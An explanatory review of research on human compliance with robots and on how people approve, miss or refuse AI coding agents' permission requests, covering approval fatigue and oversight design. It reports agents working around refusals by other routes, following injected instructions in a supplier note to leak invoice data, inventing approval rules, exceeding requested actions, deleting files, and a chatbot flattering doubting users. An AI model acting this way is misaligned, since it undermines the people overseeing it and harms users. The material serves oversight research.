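The best-supported effect is therefore that people judge a robot more favourably when it is in the room. It is probably a little more persuasive too. But we don't know how much, if at all, favourable ratings increase compliance. In the meta-analysis by Felnhofer's team, for example, believing that a human controlled a virtual character raised social presence but didn't significantly change behaviour. Only a few small experiments test whether presence makes people stay at a tedious task.

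### The researchers behind every robot

Pooling the studies can't remove a problem they all share, and the most obvious one is that a human researcher set up every session. Haring and colleagues call their experimenter the "true" authority figure. They accept that even in a session with no coach, the experimenter would probably produce some demand characteristics, which are cues about how the researchers would like participants to behave.

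Whether the experimenter stays in the room may also matter. In an experiment by Dolinski, 40 people took part in each of four versions of a Milgram-style procedure. People obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present and less when the learner was. The robot studies differed in where they put the experimenter. Haring's experimenter left the room, the one in Hungary sat behind a partition, and the one in Toronto was there only when Pepper was the helper. This could explain some of the differences between their results.

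A robot may strengthen the researchers' authority. *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies* (Young, 2024) reports research in which people were more willing to follow harmful instructions from a team that seemed to be doing hard science. A laboratory with a humanoid robot looks a lot like hard science. If participants think so, replacing a human experimenter with a robot changes their view of both the project and whoever gives the orders, and the two changes could have opposite effects on compliance.

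Payment also matters. Haring's civilians received a single payment of $30 for a session of up to an hour. As far as they knew, pressing the button to move on would take them to a test rather than let them go home. They had already set aside the hour, so they lost little by spending more of it on practice.

Haring and colleagues also dropped seven civilians who didn't finish within the one-hour limit. Some may have been slow, but others may have been the most compliant people in the study, still practising because a coach had asked them to. The real gap between the human and the robots was wider than the published one if most of the seven had the human coach, and narrower if most had a robot.

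Researchers also usually monitor the session. Haring's experimenter secretly watched through a webcam, and the team concluded that participants didn't know, partly because some talked back to the robot in strong language. But participants can assume that someone will look at the results even if they don't suspect a camera. People who had the coach on video also had a live video link beside them, while those with the coach in the room had a blank monitor. If the link made people feel more watched, it would have hidden part of any effect of presence.

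Most participants have also never dealt with such a robot, so some comply out of curiosity. The video study by Chang and colleagues rewarded curiosity, because people who agreed to a request saw a 30-second clip of what happened next, while people who declined saw four seconds of someone saying no. Some said they had agreed because they wanted to know what the robot would do. That motive would presumably wear off after a week of working with the same machine.

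Most of the tasks are harmless. A participant renaming files has no strong reason to refuse except boredom, so even a weak influence may keep them going. The same influence might have no effect if complying were expensive or cruel.

Not all of these problems spoil a comparison between two machines. If the experimenter, the payment and the novelty are the same in both groups, they can't by themselves produce a difference, but they can hide one. Suppose 40 of every 100 participants would stay for the researchers' sake whatever the machine did, and a voice and a face persuade 15% of the other 60. The gap between the groups would be 9 percentage points instead of 15, and detecting it would take nearly three times as many participants.

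### Why asking people afterwards doesn't settle it

Researchers sometimes infer authority from obedience. In the passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, the Manitoba team writes that the robot "had enough authority to pressure 46% of participants" to keep renaming files. This is a reverse inference, from a behaviour to one of its possible causes. Those participants could also have continued out of pity or politeness. If authority is defined as whatever made them continue, the explanation is circular.

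Asking participants how much authority the robot had does not by itself show why they obeyed. If those who obeyed give it higher ratings, its authority may have made them obey, or, as with the Manitoba results, obeying may have raised the ratings.

Obedience and perceived authority could also be correlated because a third factor, such as conscientiousness, raises both, even if neither affects the other. In Haring's first study, more conscientious people practised longer for the robots, although this didn't hold among the cadets. Conscientious people might also see more authority in a coach because they take instructions seriously in general. A tendency to say yes, both to requests and on questionnaires, would produce the same correlation.

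Chang's team used mediation analysis, a statistical method that tries to divide an effect according to the route it takes. They estimated a loss of about 0.02 requests through perceived authority by multiplying the chatty robot's 0.21-point drop in authority by the 0.10 requests associated with each point.

Participants saw a randomly assigned robot, so the robot's behaviour probably caused the 0.21-point drop. Perceived authority was not randomly assigned, so the 0.10 is only a correlation between two things that the same people reported. It could come from conscientiousness, a habit of saying yes, or people justifying what they had already agreed to. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) argues that even experiments can't overcome some of the threats to this kind of inference.

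The estimate of what remains, 0.13 requests, could make the chatty robot look more persuasive than it was, because the analysis compares people who gave the same authority rating. Chattiness lowered the ratings, so if two people both rated the robot 5 and only one saw the chatty version, that person probably had some other reason for the high score, such as a deferential temperament. Deferential people may well grant more requests anyway.

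The results for each request suggest a simpler explanation. About 99% of people agreed to listen to an advertisement from the chatty robot, compared with 92% for the other robot, and this request accounts for roughly 60% of the overall difference in compliance. (That share is approximate because the published counts give slightly higher averages than the paper reports.) People who had just watched a lively conversation may have expected the chatty robot's advertisement to be less dull. They also had more time to warm to the robot, because its videos lasted 130 seconds, compared with 84 for the other version.

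### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving some machines authority and withholding it from others, instead of asking participants about it afterwards. They can vary presence and the backing of the people behind the machine in the same way.

In a hypothetical experiment, a program shows people scanned receipts and asks them to type in the totals. The pay is the same however many they do. Each time someone clicks "finish", the program asks for another batch, and after four such requests it lets them stop. The wording of the requests stays the same, while three other things vary.

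| What varies | Weaker version | Stronger version | Question to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The request appears as plain text | A voice and an animated face deliver the same words | Did it feel as though someone was there? |
| Standing | The program only displays receipts | The researchers have put the program in charge of the session | Is the program entitled to decide when you finish? |
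| Backing | Nobody on the research team planned this request | The team planned the request and wants people to agree | Do the researchers want you to do another batch? |

Crossing the three conditions gives eight groups, ranging from an unplanned request by a plain-text tool to a request the whole team wants, made by a supervisor program with a voice and face. If social presence explains compliance, adding the voice and face should increase compliance in all four combinations of the other two conditions, including those where the program isn't in charge of anything.

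Two of the mixed cases help show whether people see the program as a deputy or a messenger. When the program is in charge but nobody planned the request, people who see it as a deputy should still comply, while people who see it as passing on the researchers' wishes have little reason to. When the program has no authority but the team wants the extra batch, the predictions reverse. Existing robot experiments almost never include either case, because the robot in charge usually asks for what the researchers seem to want.

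A ninth group should be offered another batch without being asked to do it. Some people would continue anyway, and without this group researchers could not tell how much the program had increased compliance.

Asking the check questions before the task might alert participants, and asking them afterwards brings back the problem of people justifying what they did. The researchers could instead ask separate volunteers, who would see the introduction and the first request, then answer the questions and stop there. Each change should affect answers to the question it targets and have little effect on answers to the other two. If the face also made people think the program was entitled to run the session, a higher compliance rate wouldn't show that presence was responsible. The volunteers should also rate how competent the program seems, since a voice might make people rely on it more.

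Chang's study shows why such checks matter. The two robots behaved differently, but viewers rated them almost the same on those differences (5.03 and 4.87 out of 7). The chatty robot was also meant to make people suspect a human operator, but that rating hardly changed (2.98 against 2.93). Perceived authority fell, so the rise in compliance can't be explained by the authority the researchers had hoped to create.

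The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people comply with the text and 60% with the voice and face. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the number of people needed in each arm is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

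Two arms of 385 make 770 people, or about 96 in each of the eight groups. The same 770 can test presence, standing and backing, because every participant counts towards all three comparisons. Running three tests raises the risk of at least one false positive to about 14%, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold would require about 513 people per arm.

One factor's effect may also depend on another. For example, a voice and face might add 10 points when the program is in charge and nothing when it isn't. Detecting that interaction takes about four times as many people, roughly 3,080. Each of the two effects is estimated from half the participants, which doubles the variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again. Testing whether all three factors depend on one another would take another fourfold increase, to more than 12,000, so researchers would do well to choose one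 interaction to test in advance.

Even 770 sessions of 80 minutes would take over a thousand hours. This helps to explain why the Manitoba comparison between the human and the Nao involved only about 27 people. Recording how long each person continues would reduce the number of people needed, because a yes-or-no result counts leaving after two minutes the same as leaving after seventy. If those times followed a bell curve, about 245 people per arm would be enough. The reduction would be smaller if many people stayed to the end.

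The larger studies of AI supervisors and robots mostly reached their size by asking people what they would do in an imagined situation. A study using a program on a screen could be large and still measure what people actually do, since thousands of participants could type in real receipts at home and decide when to stop. It would leave out the robot's body, which researchers could test separately in a laboratory with a smaller version of the same task.

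## How people respond when an AI agent asks for approval

The receipt program in the proposed experiment would ask people to keep working, but an AI agent more often asks for permission to continue its own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical approval request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex displayed a dense piece of code and asked whether to run it. The code would check that the file existed, change the word and print the result. One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

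Programmers will recognise sed -i as a command that edits files directly. Anyone else might allow it from now on just to get one word changed, and so approve later edits that they never see. Other coding agents offer much the same choice: allow the action once, allow it from now on, or refuse.

An AI agent that asks an operator for permission to act reverses the roles in most of the robot studies. In the Manitoba study, for example, participants asked the robot for permission to leave. An operator who clicks "yes" is complying with the agent's request but is not formally obeying anyone.

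Relayed intent also works differently, because the operator is often the person the agent is working for. A developer who has told an agent to tidy up a project may see its request to delete a folder as a detail of their own plan. An operator who refuses may also have to do the work themselves, whereas participants who walked out on the robot got to go home. People would therefore approve many requests even if the agent had no social influence on them.

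### What people look at before they say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

The 107 respondents could choose several answers. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 31.8% said they checked which file a request named, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

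The practitioners' reasons for approving mostly concerned what could go wrong. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than change them. Most were also more willing to approve a request if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or had clearly limited access (81.3%). Two-thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. A smaller majority (57.0%) were more willing if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Like the people who imagined Pepper guiding them round a museum, the practitioners said they judged the request more than the machine making it.

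Interviewees also described conditions in which they would hardly judge a request at all. One, imagining a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher.

After refusing an agent's request, a person may not be able to tell whether the agent has respected the refusal. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that should have made it ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt that it had got round the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can continue after a refusal without breaking any rule, by finding another way to do the task. The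 interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had done this.

This is only one person's account, but it shows how refusing an agent can differ from refusing a robot in a laboratory. In the Manitoba study, people who still refused after the robot's fourth prod could leave. An operator who refuses an agent's command may soon be asked to approve another with the same effect, or the agent may run it without the operator knowing. An operator who learns this might reasonably see less point in refusing.

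### How often people catch a bad request

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving request after request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a side effect of the old default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files.

People approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that even a very careful person would approve, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. To measure how careful people are, researchers need to see how they respond to requests they should refuse.

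Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

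The drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason people approved the commands. About 83% approved them early in the session, before they had reviewed many requests. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" in their own work. Others may have seen no reason to worry, since they were working in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything they owned. They could also have assumed that anything odd was part of the study, as some people probably did when a robot told them to pour orange juice into a plant.

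Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in making human review look bad. Even so, participants caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so people working on their own projects could catch three times as many and still miss more than half.

### When agents damage files

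Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of these, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or deleting personal documents. The rest described security flaws or demonstrated attacks.

The researchers sorted the causes into three overlapping groups. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around it, including its safeguards, contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), which lets the agent do anything without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the file setup.py contains.

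In the 80 reports, people's mistake was usually to have stopped the agent from asking for approval, so they never saw a request for the harmful action. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since an agent can otherwise make hundreds of requests in a session. That is plausible, but a report of a deleted folder seldom shows why its owner had turned the requests off. Some people may have trusted the agent, and others may have thought they had nothing important on the computer.

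These counts also don't establish that automatic approval is more dangerous than an uninformative request. Nobody knows how many people were using each when nothing went wrong, and people who lose files are much more likely to write about their experience than people who don't. The reports do show that both can lead to harm, and that better reviewing would not have prevented everything, because the researchers didn't list user review among the causes of the other 185.

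### Approving more and interrupting more

In Anthropic's usage data, people who turn off approval requests step in more often while the agent works, which suggests that they have not given up on supervising it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, using data from before the automated check became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

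These two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. A driving instructor who makes a learner ask before every turn will rarely need to grab the wheel, while one who lets the learner drive has to watch the road and sometimes step in. The second instructor gives permission less often but may supervise just as well. Many practitioners in Salerno's survey worked in the second way, with 69.2% saying they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary and 52.3% saying they checked the result at the end.

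The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise from one turn in 20 to one in 11 is modest for people who have stopped approving actions in twice as many sessions.

The interruptions may not be a sign of vigilance either. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons people interrupted, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. An impatient user can interrupt often without checking whether a command is safe. Even an attentive user may interrupt too late, because the agent can delete a folder before the user finishes reading that it is about to.

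Experienced users differ from new ones in other ways. Anthropic suggests that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have supervised agents differently from the start. The data show that more automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, but they can't show whether experienced users catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each action.

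### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than a person can properly review, so people fall back on quick judgements and tire of approving.
2. As the agent does more of the work, people lose track of what is going on, and over time they lose the skills they would need to judge it.
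3. Serious mistakes are rare and hard to spot, so people face them when they are least prepared.

The second and third steps come from Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system can do alone, the worse its human operator gets at taking over. She called this the irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues summarize their version as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the problem could reinforce itself, because if developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smooth requests rather than good ones.

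The experiment with dangerous commands gives good support for the first step, since people caught fewer of these commands as the number of requests grew. But their attention declined within a single session, and it might recover after a night's sleep.

Neither that experiment nor Anthropic's usage data measured whether people lose skill over months. The rising rate of interruptions is slight evidence against such a loss, since people who had entirely lost track of the work would have little reason to interrupt. But 31.8% of the practitioners surveyed said they relax their oversight as an agent proves reliable, which may be complacency or a sensible way to use limited attention. Researchers could investigate which it is by following the same people for several months and occasionally planting an error in the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to monitor reviewers,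 and the results would be a fair test of their own argument.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a real difference, but Anthropic's experienced users do seem to have adapted, though not necessarily well, by changing when they step in.

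The feedback loop remains a prediction, but the figures from Claude Code show why it could happen. When people approve 97% of requests and most testers approve a plainly dangerous one, an approval is poor evidence that an action was good. An agent trained on such approvals would learn very little about safety from them.

Software companies have responded to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default for many Claude Code users. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has launched a similar check, and Gomes and McPeak of Cursor give the same reason, that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. These checks do remove people from decisions, but someone who approves dangerous commands without reading them was already providing little oversight.

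### Four reasons for a wrong approval

There are at least four reasons an operator might approve a request they should have refused, and each suggests something different that might have changed their mind.

| Reason | What happened | What might have changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | They had stopped reading after dozens of requests | A break |
| Missing information | The request didn't show what the action would do | Seeing its consequences |
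| Trust in the agent's competence | They assumed the agent had got it right | Seeing it make similar mistakes |
| Deference to the agent's standing | They felt it wasn't their place to overrule it | Learning that nobody had given it that standing |

Approval requests usually arrive as plain text, so social presence probably matters less here than it did with the robots, which is why it isn't in the table.

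Researchers have measured missing information in approval requests most directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the user had forbidden this.

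The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional request, people approved 55.0% of the bad ones, compared with 43.3% when they could see the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they also had the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. A fourth version contained the same facts as the log but explained how the earlier steps led to the present one. With this version, people approved 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

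Only 20 people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but missing information does seem to matter. It isn't the only cause of bad approvals, since people with the full log still approved about a third of the bad requests. People can also overlook facts that are on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long display of an agent's steps.

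More information can also add to fatigue. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional request and 39 with the log. At 39 seconds each, 50 requests would take over half an hour.

Another experiment limited both fatigue and missing information, and people still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every approval request described the action in plain language.

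Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse each action, and they approved the seven actions that went too far 40.3% of the time. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since there were only 18 short requests. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. The day was also imaginary, so participants weren't spending their own $25.

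Another 35 people first set rules for each kind of action: allow, ask or never. They mostly chose "ask", and they then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. If fatigue caused the approvals, this group should have approved a smaller share than the first group, because it saw fewer requests, about 11 per person on average. The comparison is imperfect, because "never" rules blocked some actions before anyone saw a request, and Yan didn't assign all the participants at random. Even counting the actions that the rules blocked, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in this group. Perhaps people felt that setting rules had already protected them.

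The evidence on trust in the agent's competence is weaker. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that participants who trusted an AI more to be correct were more likely to miss that an agent was deceiving them, but this is only a correlation.

None of these experiments measured whether people defer to an agent because of its standing. The closest measure was the practitioner survey's question about trust in "the tool or vendor", but someone might trust a vendor because its software works well, which has nothing to do with standing, or because their employer has approved it, which does.

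Rejection rates offer some indirect evidence against deference. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and people reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. The agent has the same standing in both cases, so people who felt unable to overrule it should have accepted its plans too. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and people may reject a plan only to ask for changes.

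People seem more likely to defer to an agent when it also acts for someone else, such as their employer. Suppose a company has installed an agent and decided what it can access before a new employee arrives. If the agent asks to change a customer database, the employee might assume that someone senior wanted it to have that power, and approve the request despite some doubts. To test this, researchers could show all participants the same requests and the same record of the agent's past errors, but tell half of them that the company had put the agent in charge of the database and the other half that it was only there to help. If the first group approved more of the bad requests, the agent's perceived authority would be the likely reason.

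## What the findings imply for overseeing AI agents

If an employee hesitates to refuse an agent because the company has put it in charge of a database, the agent has some of the influence that researchers have looked for in robots. The case for expecting this goes roughly as follows:

1. Robots get people to comply with unwelcome requests partly through social presence, perceived authority or the backing of whoever deployed them.
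2. Most AI agents have no body, but they write fluently, which can make up for it.
3. An employer or vendor has deployed the agent, so it has some official position.
4. Its requests therefore seem to carry that party's approval.
5. So operators will approve some requests that they would otherwise have refused.

Of the differences between AI agents and the robots studied, the lack of a body matters least. In the Manitoba experiment, a box with flashing lights kept people renaming files about as well as a humanoid robot did, so an agent probably loses little influence by being only text on a screen.

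Fluent writing may well lead operators to approve more of an agent's requests, probably by making the agent seem reliable rather than by creating a sense of social presence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers as a sign of accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on answers containing expressions of certainty about 65% of the time. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) suggests that trust in AI depends more on whether it seems coherent than on whether it seems warm. An operator who approves a request because it reads well is therefore trusting the agent to be right, as they might trust a well-written manual.

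### An agent with a job title

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether an official position changes how people check an AI's work. They gave 813 managers in human resources and finance the same five documents and 20 minutes to find the errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisational chart. A third group read that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex.

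On average, the description made no significant difference. But in the researchers' larger survey of 1,261 managers, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its org charts. Managers from these organisations scored 44 out of 100 for accuracy when checking the tool's drafts, and about 7 points lower when checking ALEX-3's. The score combines the share of errors they found with the share of their corrections that were right. They also took less responsibility for ALEX-3's documents, giving themselves about 9 fewer points out of 100 and the AI about 8 more. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

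This finding needs replication, because it comes from a subgroup of perhaps 60 managers per description in an experiment with no overall effect. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and may have seemed more proven. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers didn't check his work any less carefully.

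ALEX-3 was also subordinate to the managers, so they were not obeying a superior. Its position seems to have weakened oversight by letting them put part of the blame on it. An agent that outranked its operator might have more influence, but the evidence from robots is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* describes one experiment in which people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority, and other experiments with conflicting results.

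### Requests that nobody approved

The analogy with robots fails at the fourth step because an employer who installs an agent has approved its use but not everything it will ask for.

An agent's request sometimes originates with a stranger. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) examines agents on Android phones, which read web pages and notifications and then act with the user's authority. The recipient or text of a message may come from a web page the agent has read, and a user can't tell this from knowing which app made the request.

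Other requests are based on rules that nobody set. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), agents wrote summaries of their own work, and some of these contained invented approval rules. One vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval", seems to have caused much of the problem. The researchers replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. Two models each ran 960 tasks with each version, and the number of runs in which an agent asked for unnecessary approval fell from 278 to 112. An operator who received one of these requests could easily have assumed that company policy required it.

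Operators may still believe that an agent's requests carry the company's approval, which is often false. That belief did little harm in the laboratory, because the researchers did want the files renamed, but with an agent it can lead someone to approve a deletion that nobody wanted.

### More willing or more discerning?

A company can check its operators by planting incorrect proposals among the real ones, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, and using software to block the planted ones before they take effect. The results are easier to interpret if the company also tests operators on safe requests.

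Suppose a company starts calling its agent an employee and tests its operators before and after the change. These figures are invented:

| | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| After | 98% | 45% | 2.18 | −0.96 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to human oversight. The theory assumes that each request looks more or less safe to the operator. Safe requests look safer on average, but some unsafe requests look safer than some safe ones. The operator approves any request that looks safer than a certain threshold.

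Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It shows how well the operator can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the curves. Zero is neutral, and a negative number means that the operator approves readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which here become:

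d′ = z(safe approved) − z(unsafe approved)

c = −½ × [z(safe approved) + z(unsafe approved)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Before the change, sensitivity is 1.645 − (−0.524), or about 2.17. Afterwards it is 2.054 − (−0.126), or about 2.18.

These operators can tell safe requests from unsafe ones as well as before, but have become more willing to approve both. A manager who looked only at the unsafe requests might conclude that the operators had become worse at spotting danger and retrain them unnecessarily, while one who looked only at the safe requests would think that things had improved.

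Approval fatigue could produce a different pattern, in which someone who had stopped reading would approve safe and unsafe requests at about the same rate and their sensitivity would fall towards zero. But a lower threshold doesn't prove deference, because the operators might also have come to trust the agent's competence or been in more of a hurry. To attribute the change to the new job title, the company would need to keep the old one for half of its operators over the same period.

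The test also needs many planted requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, the company would need about 160 unsafe requests before the change and 160 after it. A single operator would soon learn to expect them, so the company would have to spread them across many operators.

Asking operators how confident they are wouldn't tell us much about how well they oversee agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks, and their confidence hardly varied between tasks even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

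### A remedy for each explanation

If social presence makes operators defer, designers should remove agents' names, faces and emotional language. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether the tone of an agent's approval requests affects how often operators approve them, so the evidence comes from studies of chatbots and AI advisers.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from three AIs. They gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone for 88 participants, and compared these participants with earlier ones who had received plain advice. A separate check confirmed that people found the human-like advisers more human and more likely to have intentions of their own.

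| Prediction | Switched to the AIs' answer, plain advice | Switched, human-like advice |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Wanting a second date | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment had about 30 people per task in the human-like version, so it could have missed a modest effect, but its results give designers little reason to expect that removing a face would make much difference.

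Removing emotional language from an AI agent's requests could backfire. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people saw less risk in chatbots that used rational arguments than in those that used emotional ones, so a request in dry, technical language may look more trustworthy than an emotional one.

Tone may matter more once an operator starts asking questions. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it tended to give more data supporting the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it apologized and flattered them, then made claims about its own credibility. GPT-4 is an old model, and a record of what it wrote doesn't show how often the consultants gave in. Still, an operator who doubts a request would do better to check the folder than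 to ask the agent whether the folder matters.

If operators approve requests because they think the company or a colleague wants them to, the request should state who authorised it and who did not. For the folder, it might read, "You asked for a tidier project. The agent chose to delete this folder. Nobody else has reviewed this request." People seem to care who sends a request through a machine. In the study by Weerawardhana and colleagues, naming a specialist sender raised agreement by 12 points for two of the robot requests. This supports stating who authorised a request, but nobody has tested whether saying that a request has no sender makes people refuse it.

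The statement also has to come from something other than the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also write the explanation used to justify it. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* adds that a trustworthy source isn't enough, because approving a source doesn't mean approving every recipient or operation. Existing products fall short of this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

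A company worried about an agent's official position could call it a tool. The result with ALEX-3 gives this some support in companies that already put agents on their organization charts. Wiles and colleagues suggest that companies that want to keep the job title should pair each agent with a person who answers for its work.

If operators approve because they expect the agent to be right, showing them how often it is wrong is the obvious remedy, and it has the best evidence of the three. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people who were highly confident in their own judgement accepted 29.8% of an AI's recommendations when its stated accuracy was 80%, and 16.0% when it was lower. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's belief in an AI's accuracy had a larger effect on whether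 they delegated to it than their confidence in themselves did. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which studied a situation closer to approval requests, found that people became less willing to grant an agent permissions after it made mistakes.

An overall error rate is the same for every request, so it can make an operator more or less cautious but can't help them find the bad ones. An operator who reads that an agent is right 99% of the time may approve everything, including a deletion that wipes a drive. Approving everything is sometimes sensible, since *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that people do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. But an error rate for each kind of action would be more useful. An operator who learned that the agent gets one deletion in 12 wrong would know to check deletions closely.

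Removing a face has the same limitation, because it changes every request equally. Stating who authorised each action gives the operator information that varies between requests, so it could improve their sensitivity as well as their caution.

### Showing what the whole workflow does

The best-performing approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues shows the operator the consequences of the agent's actions. When the agent has put raw invoice data into the auditor's file, for example, the screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", and it links to the steps that support this statement. It leaves the operator to judge whether the attachment breaks the restriction.

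A monitor records the commands the agent runs and tracks which files the agent used to build others, so the facts on the screen never depend on the agent's own account.

Unsafe approvals fell as the screens improved, but so did safe ones. Applying the signal detection formulas to the combined decisions of the 20 people who used each screen gives:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
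|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
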